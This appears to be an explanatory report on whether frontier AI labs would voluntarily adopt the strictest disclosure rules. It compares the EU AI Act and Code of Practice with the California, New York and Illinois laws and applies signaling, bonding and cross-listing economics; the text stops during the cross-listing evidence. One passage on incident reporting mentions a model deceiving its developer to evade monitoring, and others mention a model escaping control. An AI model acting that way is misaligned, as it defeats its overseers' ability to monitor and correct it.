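# Would AI labs voluntarily adopt the strictest disclosure rules to show they can be trusted?

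## The question and the rules a lab could bind itself to

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require these companies to reveal how they assess and control the dangers of their models. Each set of such rules, called a disclosure regime, determines what a company must reveal and to whom, who checks it, and what happens if the company lies or stays silent. The regimes differ from place to place, and a lab that sells everywhere can follow each one only where it applies and disclose nothing more.

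A lab could apply the toughest disclosure rules in force anywhere to all its models in all its markets, hoping that customers, governments, employees and investors would trust it more. The idea comes from finance, where foreign companies that listed their shares in New York accepted stricter disclosure rules than they faced at home, and investors valued many of them more highly as a result until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the cost. A lab can also earn trust through a good safety record without accepting any outside rules, so evidence that labs are rewarded for safety does not show that they would be rewarded for disclosure.

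As of December 2026, the four regimes that matter most are the EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What the four regimes require

The European rules cover the most companies. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Heavier duties begin above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it matches the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a developer above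 it can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Act applies regardless of a company's revenue or home country. Anyone who makes a model available in the EU under their own name, whether through an online interface, a download or a cloud service, has duties as a provider.

Those duties vary by audience. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, give separate documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

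The Act states all this in general terms. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs that chapter adopts a written framework for managing risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company also sends the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, describing the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents of an incident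 report: a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the corrective steps. The initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), European Commission officials, or independent experts the Commission appoints, can demand access to a model's source code, hosting infrastructure and weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Their access can match that of the provider's own employees. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening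 formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the provider broke the law.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any lab with turnover above €500 million, so a lab with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Labs have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

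California took a lighter approach and relied on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk. The most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

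A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its security for unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models that it uses only internally. With each new model it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

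Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of its internal use of models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public gets an anonymized yearly digest starting in January 2027. No outside auditor checks any of this. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report violations or serious dangers, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

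New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a harsher bill and ended close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a developer now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. The final version also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from California's in three ways. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, and private companies must name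 every holder of 5% or more. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further than any other state. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). The engrossed bill, which preceded the signed act, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It combines California's documents with New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership statement, and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial stake in each other, and the lab may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the act, though the lab can require that this happen on its premises and under confidentiality rules. The auditor's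 report must state whether the lab substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the lab's internal controls. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The ownership statement and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, and the framework and audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

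| | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any provider on the EU market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework and risk summaries only above $500m revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California |
| Documents | Framework, Model Report, technical file, training-content summary; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries; incident reports in 15 days | As California, plus ownership statement; incident reports in 72 hours | As New York, plus yearly audit report |
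| Audience | Mostly the regulator | Public for framework and transparency report; state for the rest | As California | As California, plus redacted audit report for the public |
| Checks | Commission, with access to the model itself | State agency and Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | Independent auditor, state agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
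| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

### "Strictest" has no single answer

The EU has the strictest penalties, with maximum fines for a large lab hundreds of times higher than the American ones, although the American caps apply per violation and can add up. EU rules also cover more models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, falls under the European duties for systemic risk but under none of the three state laws.

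The ranking depends on the audience. A lab's Model Report to the AI Office contains more than California requires the lab to publish, but the Act's confidentiality rules cover what the Office receives. The sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions only "publication of framework and model report summaries as necessary". California requires labs to post the framework itself on their websites, along with summaries of their risk assessments. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers can read the Californian documents, but it will probably never see a Model Report and has to rely on a regulator having one.

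The EU's Code of Practice and the three state laws require labs to report different incidents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the exfiltration of a model's weights among the serious incidents that a signatory must report. Under the three state laws, a theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model, outside any test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring, and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, all three states require a report even if no harm follows. AI Frontiers' list for the Code consists of harms and security breaches, including deaths, severe injury to physical or mental health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cyber incidents.

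Which rule is strictest also depends on whether speed or detail matters more. New York and Illinois require a report of every critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short plain statement. The Code allows more time for most categories of incident, but then requires an account of the cause and regular updates. Its deadline is shorter only for critical infrastructure, where ALLAI gives it as two days. A regulator would prefer New York's rule when it needs to act this week and the Code when it wants to know what went wrong.

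The same goes for checking. The Commission can inspect a model at any depth, but it does not have to inspect every lab every year. The Illinois auditor must come every year, but it cannot order anything and has to rely on its report and the publicity that follows. It is hard to say which a dishonest company would fear more, and it probably depends on how many staff the AI Office can assign to inspections.

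The European duties apply when a lab places a model on the market. The Commission interprets this to include using a model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, but a model that a lab uses only for its own research fits the category poorly. The state laws cover internal use directly, through the framework and the periodic summaries.

In the American states, a company partly determines how strict its own rules are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law: developers, who hold much of the technical knowledge, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The law names the ten topics and leaves the content of each to the lab. Once the lab publishes its commitments, though, they are binding. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* notes that a developer that breaks its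 own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that makes detailed promises therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that makes vague ones, which gives lawyers a reason to advise vagueness. Two labs can both be subject to SB 53 but have very different obligations.

"Strictest" therefore has two workable meanings. A lab could adopt one whole regime, and the EU's, including the Code, would be the natural choice for its detail, reach and penalties. Or it could combine the toughest rule on each point, taking the Model Report and broad list of incidents from the Code, the deadline from New York, publication from California and the audit from Illinois. The four sets of rules are compatible enough for a lab to do this, and it would then disclose more than any existing law requires. But no single authority would enforce the combination, whereas a lab that adopted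 one whole regime would have an enforcer, though only within that enforcer's jurisdiction.

A lab that promises to follow the strictest rules anywhere is also committing to rules that have not been written yet. New York's office can add reporting duties. The European Commission was reviewing its 10²⁵ threshold in 2026, according to its *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under the AI Act*. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state law's definitions. Lawmakers can also weaken the rules, as New York did when it cut its penalties, and federal bills could override the state laws altogether.

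### What "voluntary" can mean

Most large labs cannot choose whether disclosure laws cover them. A company with a global product sells in Europe, so it falls under the AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, since developers will deploy the same models in those states as in the rest of the country. According to Dougherty, Illinois lawmakers say the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Few companies would give up that much business to avoid publishing a framework.

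California's legislature noted in SB 53 that publishing frameworks had already become a voluntary industry practice among the major developers, but that reporting across companies was still inconsistent and insufficient. The law then made compulsory what had been voluntary in 2024, so a lab that wants credit for openness now has to do more than the law requires.

Labs can still choose whether to sign the EU Code. A developer that refuses has the same duties under the AI Act, but must persuade the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. These advantages make a signature harder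 to interpret, since a lab may sign because it welcomes scrutiny or because signing is the easiest way to comply. A signature still has some value to outsiders, who can read the Code to learn what the company undertook to do, whereas a non-signatory makes its case to the Commission.

A company can also sign part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. Two signatories can therefore have committed to quite different disclosures.

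The more interesting choices go beyond what the law requires. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or surpass the best industry practice, and to report critical incidents with models below the frontier threshold. A lab could apply its framework to smaller models, report weight thefts that hurt nobody, or publish what the law lets it send to officials in confidence. As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so a lab that hired an independent auditor now and published the result would be acting a year before Illinois requires it.

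Worldwide adoption, the broadest of these extensions, means applying one jurisdiction's disclosure rules to all of a lab's models and markets, including where no law requires it. This adds little for a framework or transparency report on a public website, which readers everywhere can already see. It adds more when documents go to a regulator or when the lab doesn't release the model in the covered market. For example, a lab that released a system in Asia but not in Europe would not owe the AI Office a Model Report for it. Under worldwide adoption, the lab would write the report anyway and then have to decide who should receive it, since many countries have no office with the staff or legal power to protect such a document.

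A lab can make such a promise partly binding under California's law by writing the wider commitment into its published framework. Breaking it then becomes a violation that the Attorney General can pursue. This constraint is weak, though, because the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so promises about copyright or ordinary product failures fit badly. The penalty is also capped at $1 million per violation. And the lab can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication has some value because it lets people see the lab retreat from its commitment, but retreating would still cost the lab little.

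An Illinois bill, separate from the one that became law, would reward developers for accepting the European rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The reward would be protection from lawsuits, which does not fit the idea that strict rules make a company more accountable.

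### Developers outside these markets

Some developers have a more genuine choice. A company that sells only in its home country in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, or one that trains large models but has less than $500 million in revenue, can stay outside most or all of the four regimes. If it accepts any of their duties, it does so without legal pressure.

A company can become a provider under EU law without opening a European office, because offering a model's weights for download counts as placing it on the Union market. A free and open-source license removes some duties for ordinary models, but not for models with systemic risk. New York's law explicitly covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state.

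A developer that really is outside these laws gains less by volunteering than it might expect. In all three American laws, the main penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A smaller company can publish a framework in exactly the Californian form, but the state cannot fine it under that clause for ignoring the document. The company has taken on the duties without the penalties that would make outsiders believe it will meet them. In Europe, by contrast, a company that places a model on the Union market comes under the whole Act, fines included, and must appoint a representative there if it is based elsewhere. A developer outside the law can therefore bind itself by entering that market, just as a foreign company once came under American securities law by listing in New York.

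## How accepting strict rules can make a company believable

A lab knows far more than outsiders about how dangerous its models are and how carefully it handles them. A careless lab can make the same reassuring claims as a careful one, and if outsiders cannot tell them apart, they will treat both as average. The careful lab then gets no return on the money it spent on care. Economists call this the lemons problem, after American slang for a bad used car.

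A company can make itself more believable by publishing evidence that others can check, doing something that would hurt a worse company more, or accepting penalties for its own future misconduct. Strict disclosure rules can help with all three, though some parts of the rules matter much more than others.

### Why silence looks bad, and why companies stay silent

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that a seller may tell the whole truth even if the law bans lying but does not require disclosure. Its example is a box that can hold 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller cannot lie, but can say nothing or something vague. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least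 six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer always assumes the worst that fits the statement, so the seller might as well give the exact number.

The same reasoning applies to a whole group. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more show their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. The remaining students then average 2.45, and those above that show their grades too. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades have nothing to gain by showing them. Economists call this unraveling.

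Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, which is when a seller has the most reason to mislead. He cared about this case because buyers know least about new products, and often only one firm sells them. Frontier AI is close to this case because its products are new and only a handful of firms sell them. If the argument applied fully, a ban on lying would make disclosure laws unnecessary.

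It needs strong assumptions, though. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. But this works only if buyers can tell when he is withholding something. Readers of a lab's transparency report may be able to confirm that the lab ran the tests it describes, but not that it ran no others. An Illinois auditor reading unredacted documents has a better chance of spotting omissions, as does a European inspector with an employee's access. On Milgrom's logic, this ability to spot omissions is the main thing a strict regime adds to a lab's own publications.

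Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A lab that chooses the topics for a long safety document can likewise pick those that make it look best. Rules that fix the list of topics, as California's do, limit that choice.

Even where nobody can lie, real companies keep plenty to themselves. Robert Verrecchia's explanation, from 1983, is that disclosure costs something, because the company has to produce and check the information or because it helps rivals. As Smith sets out the model, a company discloses only if its quality is at or above a threshold T, where

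T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

Here x is the company's quality, c is the cost of disclosing it, and the right-hand side is the average quality of the companies that stay silent. At the threshold, a company does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 20, and buyers value a silent company at 10. If disclosure costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and buyers value a silent company at 30. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses. As the cost rises, more companies of decent quality stay silent, so buyers have less reason to hold silence against any of them.

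How much a lab loses by disclosing depends on what it discloses. Smith points out that good news about a company can be bad news for its competitors, for example when it has lowered its production costs, and then the company has a strong reason to publish. The company loses by sharing good news that encourages competitors, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. A lab gives rivals little by showing that it guards its weights well, but if it shows that a new training method produces a much more capable model, they learn where to spend their money. A Model Report may contain both kinds of information, so a lab could reasonably want to show its precautions and hide its results.

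Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later result that a company loses more by withholding more precise information, so the threshold for disclosing it is lower. Tests for dangerous capabilities often give rough answers, which weakens the pressure on labs to publish, since readers would learn less from the results and so infer less when a lab withholds them.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose release would not affect future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it cannot prove that. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers who know nothing. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no cost of disclosure. If half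 of all companies have no evidence about their own quality, those with evidence stay silent whenever it puts them below about 41, and investors value every silent company at about 41. If only one company in ten lacks evidence, the threshold falls to about 24.

For an AI lab, the equivalent excuse is "we have not tested for that". Outsiders cannot easily tell a lab that never looked from one that looked and disliked the result. A law can remove this excuse by requiring every lab to carry out an assessment and publish a summary. Outsiders can then again take silence as a sign of bad results. This is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than the claim that companies would otherwise lie.

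Smith adds that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. He suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they wait. Both motives depend on what happens later, which a model of a single sale leaves out.

### Signals

Some qualities are too hard to describe or check. Grossman's example is a doctor, who cannot give a patient four years of medical training to prove competence. Similarly, a lab cannot easily prove that it has a careful culture. Grossman's solution is for the seller to offer a warranty against something both sides can observe, such as a breakdown. Buyers will be as suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty as of one who won't say how many apples are in the box.

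A warranty is a poor way for an AI lab to show that it is careful about the worst catastrophes, because the harm could exceed everything the lab owns. Neither a careful lab nor a careless one could pay for that much damage, so the promise wouldn't help outsiders tell them apart. Outsiders need to see some other action that is easier for careful labs to take than for careless ones.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) presents the standard model of such an action. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Employers can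 therefore use education to identify the more productive workers, even though it doesn't make anyone more productive.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would serve the same purpose. The lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) state more generally that if the cost of a signal is negatively correlated with productivity, an infinite number of equilibria reveal which workers are more productive. The model doesn't make employers settle on the least costly equilibrium, so workers may spend much more than necessary to prove their productivity.

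Accepting strict disclosure rules works as a signal only if the rules burden a careless lab more than a careful one. Paperwork alone does not do this, since a careless lab can hire the same lawyers to write the same framework, and may even spend less because it has fewer tests to describe. The most obvious extra burden on a careless lab is the risk of getting caught.

Grossman also discusses how buyers learn what a signal means. In a later model of Spence's, where the signal is a warranty instead of a diploma, buyers have to know the statistical relationship between warranties and quality. In Grossman's own model, buyers need no experience and reason from the seller's motives. This matters for AI because there are only a few frontier labs, and no long record for comparing those that have accepted strict rules with those that haven't. Someone judging a lab that has accepted strict rules has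 to ask whether a careless lab would have accepted them too, and needs to know the penalties to answer.

### Bonding

Bonding changes how a company behaves, because the company accepts outside rules and penalties that give it more to lose from future misconduct. In Spence's model, by contrast, the diploma doesn't make the worker more productive, and in Grossman's, what the seller says doesn't change what is in the box of apples.

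The idea comes from conflicts between shareholders. A founder who controls a company can enrich himself at the other owners' expense, for instance by selling its assets cheaply to another business he owns. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them. Suppose the founder could take 20 this way but needs outside money for a project that would earn him 30. If he can get the money only by accepting strict rules, he is better off giving up the 20.

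Stulz (1999), in *Globalization, Corporate Finance, and the Cost of Capital*, argued more broadly that global capital markets lower the cost of finance partly because more investors monitor managers. The law professor John Coffee applied this logic to cross-listing, which means listing shares on a foreign exchange as well as at home. According to Licht's *Cross-Listing and Corporate Governance*, Coffee proposed in 1999 that large companies were choosing American exchanges to commit themselves to stricter disclosure and governance rules than their home countries imposed. In a later version of the argument, he expected good companies that wanted money from small investors to gather on exchanges with demanding rules, while companies that cared less about such investors would trade elsewhere.

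A bond has to be hard to escape, because a company that could drop the rules as soon as they became inconvenient would have promised very little. Edward Rock, another law professor whom Licht discusses, compared American securities law to a lobster trap, easy to enter and hard to leave. He also argued that only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, could credibly promise to enforce its own rules, because of its monopoly over criminal sanctions and its history of demanding full disclosure.

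A company's commitment to strict rules can fail if the rules are later weakened, as happened with stock exchanges. In 1988 Jeffrey Gordon argued that companies could commit to giving every share one vote by listing on the New York Stock Exchange, which required it. Licht writes that American exchanges later gave up protecting investors in favor of rules that suited managers. The rule that bound the companies disappeared, even though they had followed it. A lab that ties its reputation to an AI law takes the same risk, as New York's cut in penalties showed.

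Licht's main objection is that companies list in New York in spite of its disclosure rules. Coffee held that companies would not leave to avoid the SEC, because they would lose access to the dominant market. If so, Licht replies, they are there for cheaper finance and visibility. Similarly, AI labs operate in Europe to reach customers, so their presence there reveals little about their attitude to strict rules. Outsiders learn more from a lab that accepts rules it could have avoided without giving up a market.

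Coffee and Rock relied mainly on legal bonding, which works through courts and regulators. Reputational bonding works through the fear of losing a good name. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) summarizes the classic model of reputational bonding, by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981). In that model, buyers pay more than the product costs to make, and sellers keep quality high to avoid losing those future profits. Suppose a lab earns an extra 10 a year from being trusted. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, that income is worth 100 today. A shortcut that saves 60 is then a bad idea if customers are sure to find out. If they have only an even chance of finding out, the expected loss is 50 and the shortcut is worth taking. Disclosure rules strengthen reputational bonding even when the fines are small, because they make discovery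 more likely.

### When only careful labs adopt

These ideas combine into a condition for adoption. Let V be the reward a lab gets when outsiders believe it is careful because it accepted a strict regime. The regime costs every lab k in compliance. If the lab breaks the rules and an authority catches it, it pays a penalty F, which is best understood as the fine plus any business lost through the scandal. Careful labs incur the penalty with probability p₁ each year and careless ones with a higher probability p₂. The regime separates the two kinds if

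k + p₁F < V < k + p₂F.

The reward must exceed what the regime costs a careful lab and fall short of what it costs a careless one.

Suppose the benefit of adopting the rules, V, is 100, compliance costs 20 and the fine is 200. A careful lab has a 5% chance of being fined each year, and a careless lab has a 60% chance. The careful lab's expected cost is 20 + 10 = 30, so it gains 70 by adopting. The careless lab's expected cost is 20 + 120 = 140, so it would lose 40. Only careful labs adopt, and outsiders are right to trust the label.

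If enforcement is cut to a quarter, the chance of a penalty drops to 1.25% for careful labs and 15% for careless ones, and their costs drop to 22.5 and 50. Both costs are below 100, so careless labs want the label too. If one lab in four is careless, outsiders can no longer be sure what the label means, and they pay 75 for it. That still covers every lab's costs, so all of them adopt it. The careless labs do so without changing their behavior, which is label adoption, and the careful labs' gain falls from 70 to 52.5.

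Finally, if enforcement returns to its original level but the cost of compliance rises to 95, the careful lab would pay 105 in total for a reward of 100, and the careless lab would pay 215, so neither would adopt the rules.

| | Chance of penalty, careful / careless | Compliance cost | Total cost, careful / careless | Reward for the label | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | 5% / 60% | 20 | 30 / 140 | 100 | Careful labs only |
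| A quarter of the enforcement | 1.25% / 15% | 20 | 22.5 / 50 | 75 | All labs |
| Full enforcement, expensive compliance | 5% / 60% | 95 | 105 / 215 | At most 100 | None |

A regime can therefore fail because enforcement is so weak that many companies sign but each signature means little, or because compliance is so expensive that none sign. Foreign companies listed in New York faced a form of the cost problem when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made compliance more expensive. Licht thinks they also benefited from a form of weak enforcement. He says the SEC deliberately exempted them from some of its rules on corporate insiders and had an informal policy of not enforcing the rest against them.

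A higher fine can make up for weaker enforcement, since only the product of the two matters. If enforcement were a quarter as strong as in the example, a fine of 800 would restore the original costs. American caps on fines are too low for that, so for a lab with billions in revenue, nearly all of F has to come from lost business.

Bonding also depends on enforcement, which determines whether careless labs improve. Under full enforcement, a careful lab ends up with 70, while a careless one stays outside the rules and ends up with nothing. A careless lab would therefore reform if doing so cost less than 70. With a quarter of the enforcement, a careful lab ends up with 52.5 and a careless one with 25, so the careless lab would reform only if doing so cost less than 27.5. Weak enforcement makes the label less informative and removes most of the incentive to become careful.

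The third consequence is that a voluntary standard gets started more easily in an industry that people distrust. The reward of 100 assumes that outsiders regard every lab without the label as careless, but they have no reason to before any lab has adopted the standard. If one lab in four is careless, they value each lab at 75, so the first careful lab to adopt would gain only 25, at a cost of 30, and every lab waits. If outsiders thought that half of all labs were careless, they would value each at 50, and the first adopter would gain 50. In an industry that people trust more, the standard may need a push, perhaps from a government or a large customer that refuses to deal with labs that have not accepted the rules.

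V must also leave out whatever the lab would have earned anyway. A lab that outsiders already consider careful, because of its record or its published research, gains little from a label that confirms it. Careful labs that outsiders know little about gain the most.

### Who is protected and who pays

V is easy to find in the finance theory because the shareholders whom securities disclosure protects also set the share price. If strict rules make it harder for a founder to take their money, they pay more for the shares, and the founder gains when he sells new ones.

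If an AI model contributed to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone release a pathogen or attack a power grid, most of the victims would never have bought anything from its developer. If a lab had 400 million users in a world of 8 billion people and the harm struck at random, its users would bear a twentieth of it. Even perfectly informed customers would consider only that twentieth when choosing a lab if they cared only about themselves.

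Customers have less reason to demand strict rules from an AI lab than shareholders have to demand them from a founder. A shareholder who distrusts a founder can avoid the risk by selling, but a customer who switches to another lab is just as exposed if the first lab's model escapes or helps a terrorist. Paying extra for a safer supplier is therefore closer to making a donation than to buying protection, unless the customer is large enough for its choice to change how the lab behaves. In Coffee's theory, the founder has to accept strict rules because the people he might rob can refuse to buy his shares. An AI lab faces no such pressure from bystanders, who have no purchase to refuse.

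Customers have reason to care about some of the disclosures the rules require. Companies that build on a model have a direct interest in the documentation that the EU makes its developer give them. Customers may also care whether a supplier reports security breaches, since their own data could be involved. But the catastrophic-risk disclosures at the center of the three state laws mostly protect people other than the buyer and seller.

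A lab's reward for taking care over catastrophic risks has to come indirectly. Business customers might see that care as evidence of care in general, or worry that a regulator could pull a reckless supplier's model off the market. Governments come closest to representing the people at risk, and they can reward labs with contracts or lighter supervision. Researchers may accept lower pay to work for a lab they trust, and investors may fear lawsuits after a disaster, though they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Unlike a higher share price, each of these rewards depends on a further belief or institution, so V is probably smaller and less certain than it was for a company listing in New York.

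A small V can still be enough if compliance is cheap. A lab that follows the EU rules in Europe has already written most of the documents, so applying the rules worldwide might cost it very little. Suppose the extension costs 2 and the reward is 10. Careful labs would adopt the rules worldwide, and careless ones would stay out if they expected to lose more than 8 in penalties. But outside Europe the Commission cannot fine labs for breaking a promise to follow its rules. Without penalties, a careless lab would also get 10 for a cost of 2, so it would adopt too. The cheaper worldwide adoption is, the more its credibility depends on somebody finding out when a lab breaks its promise, and on the lab losing business as a result.

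## What foreign companies gained by listing in New York

Thousands of foreign companies have had to choose whether to list in New York and accept American disclosure rules. Most researchers agree that in the 1990s investors valued the companies that did so more highly than comparable companies that stayed at home. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference came from the rules, because a New York listing also brought richer investors, busier trading and more attention from analysts. An AI lab that applied strict disclosure rules worldwide would not get those other benefits, so only the part of the gain that came from the rules suggests what the lab could expect.

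### What each kind of listing required

Foreign companies usually enter the American market through depositary receipts, certificates that a bank issues in the United States to represent their shares. How much a company must disclose depends on where the receipts trade.

Level I receipts trade over the counter, through dealers rather than on an exchange. The company can rely on the accounts it publishes at home, translated into English where necessary. A company can also sell securities privately to large institutions under the SEC's Rule 144A, without following American accounting rules or the SEC's disclosure rules.

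The full duties begin at Level II, when the company lists on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. It must then file an annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F and, in the years these studies cover, show what its results would be under American accounting rules. A Level III company also sells new shares to the American public, which adds legal risk. For a year after the sale, investors can sue over false statements without proving intent, as Litvak (2008) explains in *The Correlation Between Cross-Listing Premia, US Stock Prices, and Volume*. After that, they must meet the harder standard that applies at Level II.

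If investors reward strict disclosure, companies at Levels II and III should be worth more than companies at Level I or in private placements, which get some of the same publicity and investors.

### The size of the premium

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2001, published 2004). Their sample included 714 companies with some kind of American listing and 4,078 without one, from 40 countries. It left out banks and companies with assets below $100 million. For each company they calculated Tobin's q, its market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Replacement costs were not available, so they used book value instead. A company whose assets have a book value of $100 million, and whose shares and debts are together worth $150 million, has a q of 1.5.

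At the end of 1997, the listed companies had an average q 16.5% higher than the others. The gap was about 37% for companies on a major exchange. The table shows the gap for each type of listing, averaged across countries. A t-statistic above about 2 means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Type of listing | Disclosure duties in the United States | Average gap in q | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
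| Private placement (Rule 144A) | No SEC disclosure | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Over the counter (Level I) | Home-country accounts in English | 0.11 | 1.40 |
| Exchange (Levels II and III) | Form 20-F and American accounting rules | 0.49 | 3.85 |

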